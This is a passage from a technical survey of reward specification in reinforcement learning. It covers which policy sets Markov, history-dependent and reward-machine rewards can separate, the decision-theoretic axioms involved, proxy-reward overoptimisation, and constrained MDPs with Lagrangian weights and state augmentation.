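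Skalse and Abate consider a separate reward for each environment unsatisfactory, because the designer would have to list by hand every state from which the agent can return. They consider this contrary to the spirit of reinforcement learning. The serious obstacle is not having a list of possible transitions. The labour is a minor obstacle, since a computer could use such a list to find these states quickly.

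Skalse and Abate suggest letting the agent work out the reward as it learns. Alongside its main task, the agent estimates how well it could do at a second task, returning to the start. The reward for each step is the main task's reward multiplied by a number that is 0 if the agent can no longer return and rises towards 1 as returning gets easier. The designer then specifies a rule for computing rewards instead of the rewards themselves. Skalse and Abate only sketch this method and have not tested it. As written, it needs a main reward that is never negative. If the main task gives a reward of -1 per step, entering a room with no way out raises the reward to 0, so the agent has a reason to get stuck.

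### Goals stated as outcomes

A designer who does not know the transition probabilities may also want to reward outcomes, such as reaching a goal, and leave the choice of actions to the agent. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which this goes wrong. The agent should maximise its chance of reaching a goal without ever entering a bad state. Action a1 passes through a bad state for one step and then reaches the goal. Action a2 reaches the goal without entering a bad state with probability 1 − p, and enters a bad state and stays there forever with probability p. Since a1 always fails the task, a2 is the right choice for every p below 1.

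Suppose the reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −k for each step in a bad state, with γ = 0.8. Then a1 is worth 0.8 − k and a2 is worth 0.8(1 − p) − 5pk, so the agent prefers a2 only if

k(1 − 5p) > 0.8p.

At p = 0.1, any penalty k above 0.16 separates the acceptable policies from the unacceptable ones. At p = 0.3, no penalty does, because the small chance of being stuck forever outweighs the certainty of one bad step. The inequality then holds only if k is below −0.48, which means rewarding the agent for entering bad states.

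Littman and colleagues conclude that, apart from that perverse one, no reward function creates the right incentive at p = 0.3. This is true only of rewards that give every bad state the same penalty. A reward of −1 for taking a1 in the start state and 0 for everything else works for every p below 1. But to write it, the designer must already know that a2 is the right choice, which the agent was supposed to find out.

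This solution is also unavailable when the right action depends on the probabilities. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) prove this for the task of eventually reaching a goal in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*. In their environment, action a1 reaches the goal at once with probability p and otherwise leads to a dead end. Action a2 leads to a waiting state, from which the agent moves on to the goal with probability q at each step. If p = 1 and q = 0, a1 is right, but if p is even slightly below 1 and q even slightly above 0, a2 is right because it eventually reaches the goal with probability 1.

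Discounted values change continuously with p and q, so they cannot jump in this way. If a reward gives a1 a higher value than a2 in the first case, a1 still has the higher value after a small enough change in p and q. For example, with a reward of 1 for each step at the goal, γ = 0.9, p = 0.99 and q = 0.01, a1 has a value of 8.91 and a2 has a value of 0.74. Alur and colleagues show that the same argument rules out every discounted reward, including those that depend on the history.

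A designer who knew the probabilities and could also choose γ could fix this example by setting γ above about 0.9999. But the closer p is to 1 and q to 0, the closer γ has to be to 1, so no fixed value covers every case. Replacing the discounted sum with the long-run average reward per step works for all p and q. The agent never leaves the goal once it is there, so its expected average reward is the probability that it gets there.

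*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) extends this idea to a large class of tasks defined by logical formulas. It constructs suitable average rewards that use some memory but do not depend on the transition probabilities. But for average rewards in general, no algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy after any fixed number of steps.

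## Can a reward that depends on the past separate what a Markov reward cannot?

No Markov reward and threshold can put π12 and π21 above π11 and π22 in the two-state environment, but a reward that also depends on the agent's previous action can. Suppose the reward is 1 whenever the agent's action differs from its previous one, and 0 otherwise. The policies π12 and π21 switch actions at every step after the first, so at γ = 0.9 each has value

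0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9.

The policies π11 and π22 never switch, so their value is 0. Any threshold above 0 and up to 9 separates the two sets. The reward is also an optimal realisation, since no policy can switch more often than every step.

We can make this reward Markov by adding the previous action to the state. The new environment has five states: s0 at the start, when there is no previous action, and s0 and s1 each combined with either previous action. It is an ordinary finite environment, so all the earlier results apply.

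### Diagonals that no longer cross

Each old visit count is a sum of new ones. For example, the uses of a2 in s1 now divide into those that follow a1 and those that follow a2. The original rectangle is therefore a projection of the new polytope, which has five dimensions. The rectangle's two diagonals cross, but the corresponding segments in the polytope do not, because on one of them every visit after the first step switches from the previous action, and on the other every such visit repeats it.

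Each of the four policies now visits some pair that the other three don't, so their occupancy measures are affinely independent. Therefore, for each way of sorting these four policies, there is a reward that realises it.

The new reward also gives different values to three ways of randomising that used to have the same occupancy measure. Tossing a fair coin once to choose between π12 and π21 has value 9, tossing it once to choose between π11 and π22 has value 0, and tossing it at every step has value 4.5.

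Adding the direction of the last move to the state helps the robot that must go round the block in the same way. With a reward of 1 for each step that continues in the same direction, both full circuits have value 9 and the other 14 deterministic policies have values of at most 1.71. The wandering robot, which no set of constraints could exclude without also excluding one of the circuits, has a value of about 4.5.

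A drawback of remembering the last k actions is that it can multiply the number of states by |A|ᵏ. Even the two-state environment now has 32 deterministic policies instead of 4. These produce only 16 different behaviours, and the original specification doesn't cover the 12 that use the memory.

One of the new policies takes a1 twice and then alternates, and has a value of 8.1. Another repeats the cycle a1, a1, a2, a2 and has a value of 4.26. A threshold of 5 accepts the first and rejects the second, while a threshold of 8.5 rejects both. The designer has to decide whether to accept an agent that settles into acceptable behaviour after one wrong step.

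### Reward machines

Many tasks depend on only a few facts about the past. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes the now-standard compact way to record them. A reward machine has a finite set of internal states. At each step, the relevant events that have just occurred determine its next internal state, and the current internal state determines which rewards apply. In the paper's office example, the machine starts in a state that means "no coffee yet". When the robot picks up coffee, the machine moves to a second state, in which reaching the office earns a reward of 1. If the robot steps on a decoration, the task ends without a reward.

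The reward for switching actions comes from a machine with three internal states: no action yet, last action a1, and last action a2. Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that the reward from any such machine is Markov on pairs of an environment state and an internal state. The designer can therefore compute occupancy measures for these pairs and run the same linear program as before.

A small machine can replace many constraints. The odd-even task with ten states needs 512 constraints. If the agent goes through the states in a fixed cycle, a machine with two internal states can record whether the agent has taken a2 an odd or even number of times in the current round. If the machine gives a reward of 1 at the end of each round with an odd count and then resets, every acceptable policy has a value of 0.59 and every unacceptable one has a value of 0. The environment and machine together have at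 most 20 states.

Toro Icarte and colleagues also state that the reward from their machines can depend on the history only through which of finitely many regular expressions the history matches. A regular expression is a pattern that a device with finite memory can recognise, so a machine can count up to a fixed limit but not indefinitely.

Recent extensions address different limits:

- **Counting.** Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, build machines that can store variables. One of their rules requires an agent that has moved north by some distance to move south by the same distance next. The machine may then need infinitely many internal states, so the results for finite polytopes no longer apply automatically.
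- **Reading the state directly.** An ordinary machine needs a hand-written function that turns states into events. In the version by Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, conditions such as "x is greater than 5" read the state itself, and an algorithm can learn the machine from experience. In a finite environment this saves work but makes no new tasks expressible, because every transition could count as its own event.
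- **Noise.** Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, let the machine pay random amounts, such as a fluctuating market price for ore. They prove that two machines with the same expected payments lead to the same optimal policy. Noise therefore makes the machine harder to learn but doesn't change which policies a reward can separate.

Donnelly and colleagues also show the agent the machine's internal state, because otherwise the same action in the same environment state would seem to earn different rewards at random. A designer who only wants to score the four original policies could hide the internal state to avoid labeling new policies, but standard learning algorithms assume that the agent sees everything the reward depends on.

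### What no amount of memory can express

However much a reward remembers, it assigns each history h a discounted total u(h), and a policy's value is the average of these totals:

value = Σₕ Pr(h)·u(h).

(For infinitely long histories, the sum becomes an integral.) Value is therefore linear in the probabilities of the histories, as it was in visit counts. Miura's Proposition 2 carries over, with distributions over histories replacing visit counts. For finite G and B, some history-dependent reward and threshold separate the two sets exactly when no mixture of acceptable policies produces the same distribution over histories as a mixture of unacceptable ones. If no two such mixtures agree, their distributions over the first n steps differ for some n, so a finite machine that remembers those n steps is enough to separate the sets.

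If the transitions are deterministic, each deterministic policy produces a single history. A reward that depends on enough of the past can then realise every consistent specification of deterministic policies. Outside this case, such a reward can still fail in two ways.

A reward that depends on the past cannot separate two acceptable policies from an unacceptable one that chooses between them at random at the start. Suppose a designer accepts an agent that always goes left and one that always goes right, but rejects an agent that first tosses a coin to choose between them, perhaps because the designer wants people nearby to know in advance which side the agent will use. Under any reward on histories, the coin-tosser's value is the average of the other two values, so it passes any threshold that both of them pass. Each of its runs is also a run that one of the acceptable agents could produce,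 so no single history justifies a lower reward. A reward with memory can still reject an agent that tosses a new coin at every step, because that agent's histories contain changes of direction.

The second kind of failure involves deterministic policies in an environment with chance. Suppose the environment first sends the agent to room x or room y with equal probability, and the agent stays there. The designer wants it to use a1 in one room and a2 in the other, and doesn't mind which way round. This is the XOR-like task again, but now no run shows what the agent would have done in the other room. Under every reward on histories,

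V12 + V21 = V11 + V22,

where the subscripts give the actions in x and y. Memory solved the original version only because the agent there visited both states in the same run.

A score that is not an expected reward can accept two policies and reject a coin toss between them, which no expected reward can do. Bowling and colleagues discuss an agent that first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If the agent's score is the mean of its total reward minus five times the variance, always choosing 0 scores −0.75, always choosing 1 scores 0.25, and tossing a fair coin between them scores −1.5. A threshold of −1 then accepts the first two policies and rejects the coin toss.

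There is no obvious best choice among these alternatives. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares many of them by which policy rankings they can express. Reward machines, temporal logic, long-run average reward and rewards with an added bonus or penalty for properties of the policy itself can each express some ranking that none of the others can. The paper does not compare how hard they are to optimise.

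### The independence axiom

Decision theory has a name for the condition that these specifications break. Let A, B and C be lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. The independence axiom requires that for every probability p strictly between 0 and 1, A is at least as good as B exactly when

pA + (1 − p)C is at least as good as pB + (1 − p)C.

In Bowling and colleagues' example of the independence axiom, someone who prefers an apple to a banana must also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to one between a banana and chocolate. Shakerinava and colleagues compare the axiom to a cancellation law, because the shared part, here the chocolate, drops out of the comparison. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that preferences satisfy independence, continuity, completeness (any two lotteries are comparable) and transitivity exactly when they rank lotteries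 by the expected value of some utility function.

Miura remarks that specifications without a separating reward can be thought of as violating independence, but doesn't work this out. For the XOR-like task, write ≻ for "is better than" and suppose the designer ranks every acceptable policy above every unacceptable one. Two applications of the axiom give

π12 ≻ π11, so ½π12 + ½π21 ≻ ½π11 + ½π21,
π21 ≻ π22, so ½π11 + ½π21 ≻ ½π11 + ½π22.

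By transitivity, the coin toss between π12 and π21 is better than the coin toss between π11 and π22. But the two tosses have the same occupancy measure, so if lotteries with the same occupancy measure count as the same lottery, that one lottery would have to be better than itself.

The contradiction depends on that last assumption. If the outcomes are whole histories, the two coin tosses are different lotteries, because one always leads to switching and the other to repetition. The designer can then prefer the first without violating independence, which is why adding the previous action helps.

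### A threshold needs less than independence

Independence restricts a complete ranking of policies, but a threshold only divides them into acceptable and unacceptable classes. This division requires any mixture of policies from one class to belong to that class too, though the earlier counterexample showed that this condition is not always sufficient.

Betweenness, a weaker axiom than independence, applies this requirement at every level of the ranking. Under betweenness, a mixture of two lotteries is never better than the better one or worse than the worse one. *Mixture-betweenness* (Payró, 2025) credits this weakening of independence to Chew and Dekel. *An Axiomatic Characterization of Preferences under Uncertainty* (Dekel, 1986) replaces independence with the requirement that any mixture of equally good lotteries is as good as each of them.

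Independence makes the sets of equally good lotteries parallel hyperplanes, while under betweenness the hyperplanes need not be parallel. In *A simple proof of the representation theorem for betweenness preferences*, Akita derives Dekel's main result from the separation theorem, which Miura's Proposition 2 also relies on.

For example, suppose a designer ranks delivery robots by expected parcels per unit of expected energy. Robot A delivers 10 parcels using 5 units of energy, and robot B delivers 3 using 1 unit, so B ranks higher. Now mix each of them equally with a robot that uses 5 units and delivers nothing. The mixture with A delivers 1 parcel per unit and the mixture with B delivers only 0.5, so the order reverses, which violates independence. A single reward and threshold can still express any one cutoff in this ranking. To require at least 2 parcels per unit, the designer gives a reward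 of 1 per parcel and −2 per unit of energy, with a threshold of 0, but requiring 3 parcels per unit needs a different reward.

Assuming only betweenness does not make the XOR-like task separable under Markov rewards. The centre of the rectangle would have to be at least as good as the worse acceptable policy and no better than the better unacceptable one, which is impossible if every acceptable policy is better than every unacceptable one. Rejecting a coin toss between two acceptable policies violates betweenness even when the lotteries are over whole histories.

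Whether that rejection is irrational depends on where the randomness comes from. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) applies the independence axiom only to randomness in the environment and treats the agent's own randomising as part of its choice. The paper uses this distinction to justify bonuses for randomising, but a designer who dislikes coin tosses could instead add a penalty. The penalty would not apply to an agent that follows a fixed rule based on a coin toss in the environment.

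Constraints, the other remedy for the XOR-like task, also violate betweenness. Miura's two constraints require at least 2 expected discounted uses of each action. The coin toss between π11 and π22 has 5 of each, so it satisfies both constraints, although neither policy does on its own. Once the coin lands on heads, the agent follows π11, which the designer rejects. Bowling and colleagues object to constrained decision problems for this reason. They argue that what counts as good behaviour after some history should not depend on pasts that never happened.

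A reward with memory can apply the limit to each run instead of to the average. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) studies agents that keep a running total as part of their state. Abel and Ho note that this allows goals such as keeping the total within a given range. Choosing between π11 and π22 by coin toss would then fail on every run, because each run uses one of the actions 10 times and the other not at all.

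### The axiom that makes a reward Markov

Bowling and colleagues start from preferences between probability distributions over finite histories. The four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms give each history a utility u, and the designer can reward the agent with the change in u at every step. This reward may depend on the entire history, so they add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference.

Let t be a single transition, such as taking a1 in s0, and let t·A mean that t happens first and A follows. The axiom requires the following two lotteries to be equally good:

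- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and B otherwise
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and A otherwise.

Here γ(t) is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that may depend on the transition. Writing out the expected utilities and rearranging gives

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)·[u(A) − u(B)].

Putting the same step before two futures may therefore shrink the difference between them, but cannot reverse it. If B is the empty history, with utility 0, and r(t) is the utility of t alone, the equation becomes

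u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(A),

which is the recursion for a discounted sum of Markov rewards. Their Theorem 4.1 states that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when such a reward and discount function exist. The constant γ in the earlier sections is a special case.

They then reinterpret Abel and colleagues' two counterexamples. The first separates two policies that differ only in an unreachable state and so produce identical distributions over histories. This violates the earlier assumption that preferences between policies depend only on those distributions, but it violates no axiom about histories.

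The second counterexample, the XOR-like task, violates the fifth axiom. The designer prefers a2 to a1 in s1 after taking a1 in s0, and the reverse after taking a2 in s0. Whichever future is better on its own, one of the two first steps therefore reverses the order. The printed argument uses only one of these first steps, which isn't enough for a contradiction. This diagnosis is compatible with Miura's, because the task violates independence if lotteries are occupancy measures and temporal γ-indifference if they are distributions over histories.

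Bowling and colleagues also attribute the variance example to the fifth axiom. The best policy there is to choose the opposite of the first reward, and a Markov reward can make that policy optimal if the first reward is added to the state. But the variance score also violates independence, because it ranks a coin toss between two options below both of them, so a Markov reward can't reproduce the whole ranking on any enlarged state.

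### Is the reward or the state to blame?

Abel and colleagues take the state as given. It must contain enough information to predict the next state, but may not contain enough to describe the task. One can therefore read their result as a limit of Markov rewards or as a sign that they chose the wrong state. David Abel and Will Dabney co-wrote both papers, so the two readings don't come from opposing groups of researchers.

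When a Markov reward cannot separate the policies, there are good reasons to attribute this to the reward rather than the state. A designer often cannot choose the agent's state and, as Abel and colleagues point out, may not know how the agent represents it. The claim that Markov rewards are enough also becomes much weaker if the state can be expanded to suit any task. In the extreme case the state is the whole history, and Bowling and colleagues acknowledge that a bounded agent may be unable to compute a reward that depends on all of it.

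The argument for attributing the failure to the state is that choosing a state is already part of modelling a problem. Engineers add a robot's velocity to its position when the position alone doesn't predict where it will be next, and adding its last move to describe a task is no different. Bowling and colleagues allow the designer's state to include a finite-state machine for this purpose. They also cite *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) for a simple way to construct a state that resolves the XOR-like task.

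When a small machine is enough, as it is for the XOR-like task and the robot, the state seems more likely to be the problem. The theorem about Markov rewards is still useful because the designer can learn from it that something is missing. But adding a single agent's past to its state doesn't help with the two rooms, and the preference there may still be reasonable. A company that gives the same policy to many robots might want those in room x and those in room y to use different tools. It could express this with a reward on the joint history of all the robots, which covers both rooms.

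## What does an agent trained on a separating reward do?

A designer can use a reward and a threshold c to check existing policies, accepting those with a value of at least c. During training, however, the learning algorithm gets only the reward, and it searches for the policy with the highest value regardless of the threshold.

If the specification is complete, the two uses agree, because the best deterministic policy is always acceptable. The agent doesn't have to find that policy, since any deterministic policy worth at least c is acceptable too. Training can therefore fall short of the optimal value by as much as the difference between that value and c.

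In the earlier example where only π22 is unacceptable, a reward of 1 for a1 and 0 for a2 gives π11 the highest value, 10. With a threshold of 4.74, training can fall 5.26 short of the optimum and still produce an acceptable policy. The designer could lower the threshold to just above 0, the value of π22, so the allowable shortfall depends on the gap in value between the optimum and the best unacceptable policy.

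With this threshold realisation, a fully trained agent always learns π11, and it can end up with π12 or π21 only if training stops early. With an optimal realisation, all acceptable policies are optimal, so which one the agent learns depends on chance and the starting point. The agent can safely drift between them, because any deterministic policy made up of optimal actions is also optimal and therefore acceptable.

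Many algorithms produce randomised policies, which a complete specification doesn't classify as acceptable or unacceptable. In the example, an untrained agent that picks every action at random has a value of 5, which passes the threshold of 4.74. Yet its occupancy measure is an equal mixture of those of π11 and the unacceptable π22. In general, if a policy's value is δ below the optimum and the best unacceptable policy's value is Δ below it, then any way of writing the first policy as a mixture of deterministic policies gives the unacceptable ones a total weight of at most δ/Δ. In the example, this bound is 5/10, which is exactly the weight on π22.

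### Training without a separating reward

An agent can learn an acceptable policy even if no reward separates the acceptable policies from the rest. In the XOR-like task, the designer can pick π12, one of the two acceptable policies, and give a reward of 1 for a1 in s0 and for a2 in s1, and 0 otherwise. The values are then 10 for π12, 5.26 for π11, 4.74 for π22 and 0 for π21. A fully trained agent learns π12, even though the reward ranks π21, the other acceptable policy, last.

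Skalse and Abate argue that the reward must also rank the suboptimal policies that training might produce, because training in complex environments such as robotics usually can't find the best policy. In the example, an agent that starts with the acceptable π21 and changes one action at a time has to pass through π11 or π22 to reach π12. The policy's value rises at every step, but if training stops halfway, the resulting policy is unacceptable.

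### An experiment with Q-learning

Abel and colleagues tested a designed reward in the textbook grid world with a goal square and a fire square. The grid is four squares by three, with one square walled off. Each move has a 35% chance of slipping at right angles to the chosen direction. The designer accepts two policies, both very cautious. Under both, an agent next to the fire chooses a direction that rules out slipping into it, and relies on slips to make progress.

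The agents used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state from experience. They took a random action 20% of the time while learning. There were 50 runs, each with 250 episodes of ten steps. One group received a reward designed from the specification, and the other received the usual reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for entering the fire. After each episode, the experimenters took the policy that always chose the action with the highest estimated value. They scored how closely it matched the nearer of the two acceptable policies in the states it would reach, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

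The agent quickly learned an acceptable policy with the designed reward. It learned more slowly with the usual reward and levelled off slightly below 1.

This confirms that an ordinary learning algorithm can find an acceptable policy from a designed reward, but we learn little from the comparison with the usual reward, because the score measures agreement with the two policies that the designed reward was built to favour. Abel and colleagues say that neither reward is better and that the two convey different objectives. They attribute the faster learning to the knowledge in the specification. The designed reward is calculated from the transition probabilities and the acceptable policies, whereas someone could write the usual reward knowing only where the goal and the fire are.

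The score also doesn't measure how serious a mismatch is. A policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single state gets a high score, even if its action in that state leads into the fire. The experiment didn't compare several rewards that realise the same specification, which would be necessary to find out whether separation itself helps learning.

### A policy that nobody labelled

The guarantee for complete specifications does not hold when the designer leaves some policies unlabelled. Suppose G = {π12} and B = {π11}, with a reward of 1 for a2 and 0 for a1. The reward separates the two labelled policies, since π12 has a value of 4.74 and π11 has a value of 0. But π22 has a value of 10, so the agent learns π22, which the designer has not labelled as acceptable or unacceptable.

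Computing the reward with the largest margin doesn't help. The two labelled policies both take a1 in s0 and differ only in s1, so the margin depends only on the rewards in s1. The linear program can return any rewards in s0, and those rewards determine whether the agent learns π12 or π22.

A cautious designer can treat every unlabelled policy as unacceptable. The 0/−1 reward from the visited-pair test comes as close to this as any reward can, because it penalises every action that no acceptable policy takes. Here it gives π12 a value of 0 and the other three policies negative values. If several policies are acceptable, the agent may still learn an unlabelled combination of their actions, like the robot that shuttles back and forth, but it has no incentive to take an action that none of them takes. A threshold realisation can give it that incentive.

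The designer can also label policies as they come up. After each round of training, the designer judges the policy the agent learned. If it is unacceptable, the designer adds it to B, computes a new reward and trains again. The agent can't learn the same unacceptable policy twice, as long as it finds an optimal deterministic policy and some reward still separates the labelled policies. If there are finitely many policies, the process must end, though it may take a huge number of rounds.

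### When more training makes things worse

When the labels are incomplete, the reward is a proxy for what the designer wants, and the outcome can depend on how long training lasts. Karwowski and colleagues describe training as a path through the occupancy polytope. The path follows the direction of steepest increase in the proxy reward until it hits the boundary, then continues along it. The designer's true reward may rise until the path reaches the boundary and fall after that.

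Suppose the reward is 0.5 for a2 in s0, 1 for a2 in s1 and 0 otherwise, which again separates π12 from π11. The designer's true preference is −1 for a2 in s0 and 1 for a2 in s1. An agent that starts by choosing at random has a true value of −0.26. Trained by steepest ascent on this reward, it learns to take a2 more often in both states, but faster in s1. By the time it always takes a2 in s1, it takes a2 in s0 about 72% of the time, and its true value has risen to 0.92. After that, only its behavior in s0 changes, and its true value falls to −0.53 as it comes to always take a2 there too.

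In experiments with 30,400 combinations of environment, true reward and proxy, Karwowski and colleagues found that the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. They prove that stopping early can prevent the fall if the designer knows an upper bound on the angle between the two rewards, measured after removing the parts of each reward that don't affect how policies compare. Their rule stops the agent when the proxy gains too little for the distance moved in the polytope. In the example, given the true angle of about 72°, the rule stops the agent exactly at the turn.

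The rule prevented every fall in the experiments, but it lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It also can't supply the missing labels. The agent in the example stops while still taking the wrong action in s0 most of the time.

### Why the threshold cannot go into the reward

Often the designer wants the agent to do a task as well as possible while keeping some other quantity above a limit. The designer might try to turn this constrained decision problem into an unconstrained one by adding that quantity to the reward with a suitable weight.

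Suppose an agent makes a single decision. Action a earns a task reward of 1 and a safety reward of 0, and action b does the reverse. The expected safety reward must be at least 0.5. If the agent chooses b with probability x, its expected safety reward is x and its expected task reward is 1 − x, so the best acceptable policy chooses each action with probability 0.5.

With a weight λ on safety, the combined value is

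1 − x + λx.

If λ is below 1, the agent always chooses a and violates the limit. If λ is above 1, it always chooses b and earns no task reward. If λ is 1, every policy has the same value, including always choosing a. Subtracting the limit first, so that the agent earns λ(x − 0.5) for safety, shifts every policy's value by the same constant, so the optimal policies stay the same. No other Markov reward does better, since none can make a randomised policy the only optimum.

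The limit cuts off part of the polytope and creates new corners where the cut crosses old edges. The problem is still a linear program, as Milosevic and Scherf note, but its solution may be one of the new corners, which no reward on the original polytope can make the only optimum. The new corners have a simple form, so with one limit, some optimal policy randomises between two actions in at most one state and is deterministic in every other state it visits.

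Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, asks whether constrained decision problems can be reduced to ordinary ones. Citing a textbook by Eitan Altman, he reports that the best policy for a constrained problem may have to randomise but needs no memory, and that no ordinary problem with the same states and actions is equivalent to the constrained one.

The best policy can also depend on the probability of starting in each state. In Szepesvári's example, the agent starts on the left with probability β and otherwise on the right. Moving from left to right earns 1 for the task and −1 under the limited reward, and being on the right earns 1 under both. Only the first step counts, and the expected limited reward must be at least 0. An agent on the left may therefore move with probability up to 25% if β is 0.8, but up to 67% if β is 0.6. The chance of starting on the right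 affects what the agent may do even when it started on the left. No Markov reward requires the policy to depend on the starting probabilities, because under such a reward some policy is optimal from every start.

### Rankings with thresholds in them

Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this result for rankings of all policies. They consider objectives that rank policies using only their values under several rewards. If a single Markov reward gives the same ranking, then some weighted sum of the rewards does too. Two of their corollaries concern thresholds:

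- **MaxSat** ranks policies by how many thresholds they reach. No single reward can reproduce this ranking if some policies reach one of the thresholds and others don't. (The printed definition has the order reversed.)
- **ConSat** ranks policies that miss a safety threshold by their safety, and those that reach it by their task reward. No single reward can reproduce this ranking unless the two rewards rank all policies alike, no policy exceeds the threshold, or every policy reaches it.

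The first corollary holds even with only one threshold. This is compatible with the existence of threshold realisations because only MaxSat requires all policies that reach the threshold to tie. Values under a Markov reward change continuously across the polytope, so they can't take just two levels. A reward that separates the two classes must therefore also rank policies within at least one class, and training follows that ranking.

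Under ConSat, the policy in the single-decision example should rank higher as the probability of b rises from 0 to 0.5, and lower as it rises further. Expected reward is linear in that probability, so it can't rise and then fall. In general, a single reward would have to match the safety ranking on one side of the threshold and the task ranking on the other, but a linear function increases in the same direction everywhere.

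Skalse and Abate imagine an agent whose score is the lower of two expected totals and which can add to only one of them at each step. Tossing a fair coin at every step gives the two totals equal expected values without any memory, but a single reward fails to encourage this randomising. Skalse and Abate's intuition is instead that such objectives may require a policy that remembers the past, because the agent's best choice may depend on what it has collected so far.

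### When a fixed weight is good enough

The single decision is the least favourable case for a fixed weight, because the agent switches completely between unsafe and safe behaviour at one threshold. If the threshold varies between states, the agent can switch in one state at a time.

Suppose the agent is in one of ten states, drawn uniformly at random at every step. With γ = 0.9, the expected discounted number of visits to each state is 1. In state k, action a earns a task reward of k and a safety reward of 0, while action b earns a task reward of 0 and a safety reward of 1. Total safety must be at least 4.5. The best policy that meets this limit takes b in states 1 to 4 and half the time in state 5, for a task value of 42.5. If the agent is instead trained on the task reward plus the safety reward multiplied by any weight between 5 and 6, it takes b in states 1 to 5. Its total safety is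 then 5, which is more than required, and its task value is 40, about 6% below the best.

Many designers would accept that loss to avoid randomising. Szepesvári notes that randomised decisions are hard to defend to customers or regulators who want reproducible, explainable ones. But the designer still has to find the right weight. A weight between 4 and 5 produces a policy that violates the limit, and the critical value depends on the transition probabilities, which the designer may not know.

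With several limits, even finding a deterministic policy that satisfies them can be hard. A single limit is easy, because one can maximise the limited reward and check whether the result is high enough. For two limits, Szepesvári's proof sets a lower and an upper limit on discounted visits to the start, as in the earlier ten-city example, so that only complete tours satisfy both. When roads join only some pairs of cities, deciding whether a complete tour exists is NP-hard. Checking a proposed policy is much easier here than finding an acceptable one, because it takes only one calculation of the policy's value.

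### Weights that change during training

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which no fixed weights are good enough. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, R1 and R2, and as much of the rest as possible in a base, R0. From the base it can go to either region, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. Choosing between the available actions with equal probability is optimal and splits the agent's time equally among the three places.

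Now suppose the reward is 1 in the base and the weights w1 and w2 in the two regions. If the weights differ, the agent eventually stops visiting the region with the lower weight. If they are equal and below 1, it spends half its time in the base, which leaves too little time for the two regions together. If they are equal and above 1, it stops returning to the base. If both are 1, all policies earn the same reward.

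The usual remedy is to adjust the weights during training, raising a weight when its requirement isn't met and lowering it when the requirement is exceeded. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, an agent that does this satisfies all the requirements in the long run with probability 1 and comes close to the best task reward. But its policy may never converge. Suppose the agent faces the single decision repeatedly, the safety weight starts at 0, and each choice adds 0.1 times (0.5 minus the choice's safety) to the weight. The agent chooses a for the first 20 repetitions, which raises the weight to 1. If it breaks ties in favour of b, it then alternates between b and a forever.

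The long-run averages are right, but at any moment the agent is following either "always a" or "always b", so stopping the updates and deploying the latest policy would give the wrong behaviour. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues conclude that the weights must become part of the agent's state and keep changing after training. This gives the agent a memory of how well it has met each requirement.

Szepesvári reaches a more optimistic conclusion by changing the policy slowly and the weight quickly. In his simulation of an equivalent decision, the probability of each action then settles at one half. With the speeds reversed, the policy keeps swinging between the two extremes. This is compatible with Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' result, because their agent switches fully to the best policy for each new weight, which corresponds to the reversed case. Szepesvári found the oscillations and slow convergence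 worrying even in this simple example, and knew of no complete analysis of the method.

*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) treats a wider class of goals, including constrained problems, as a game between one player that chooses the policy and another that chooses the costs. It shows that no fixed Markov reward can express these goals in general. The agent still learns from a reward at every stage, but the reward changes during training.

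According to Milosevic and Scherf, methods that improve a policy in small steps also work on constrained problems, but Q-learning does not work on them without modification. Q-learning looks for the best action in each state, and a constrained problem may have no single best action.

### Keeping a running total

If every run has to respect the limit, the agent can keep the running total described earlier as part of its state, but this alone may not be enough. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) compares an agent that has only the running total with one that also receives a penalty. In a grid world, only the agent with both performed well while respecting the limit. In a simulated motorway task, the agent with only the running total was safe but overcautious, and adding the penalty fixed this.

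The size of the penalty determines whether the agent can risk exceeding the limit. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes an earlier method by Sootla and colleagues in which the reward becomes minus infinity once the agent exceeds the limit. Any policy with a positive probability of exceeding the limit then has an expected return of minus infinity, even if its average is well within the limit. The 2026 paper instead uses a bounded penalty that changes with the running total. The agent may then sometimes exceed the limit, and the paper bounds the total violation.
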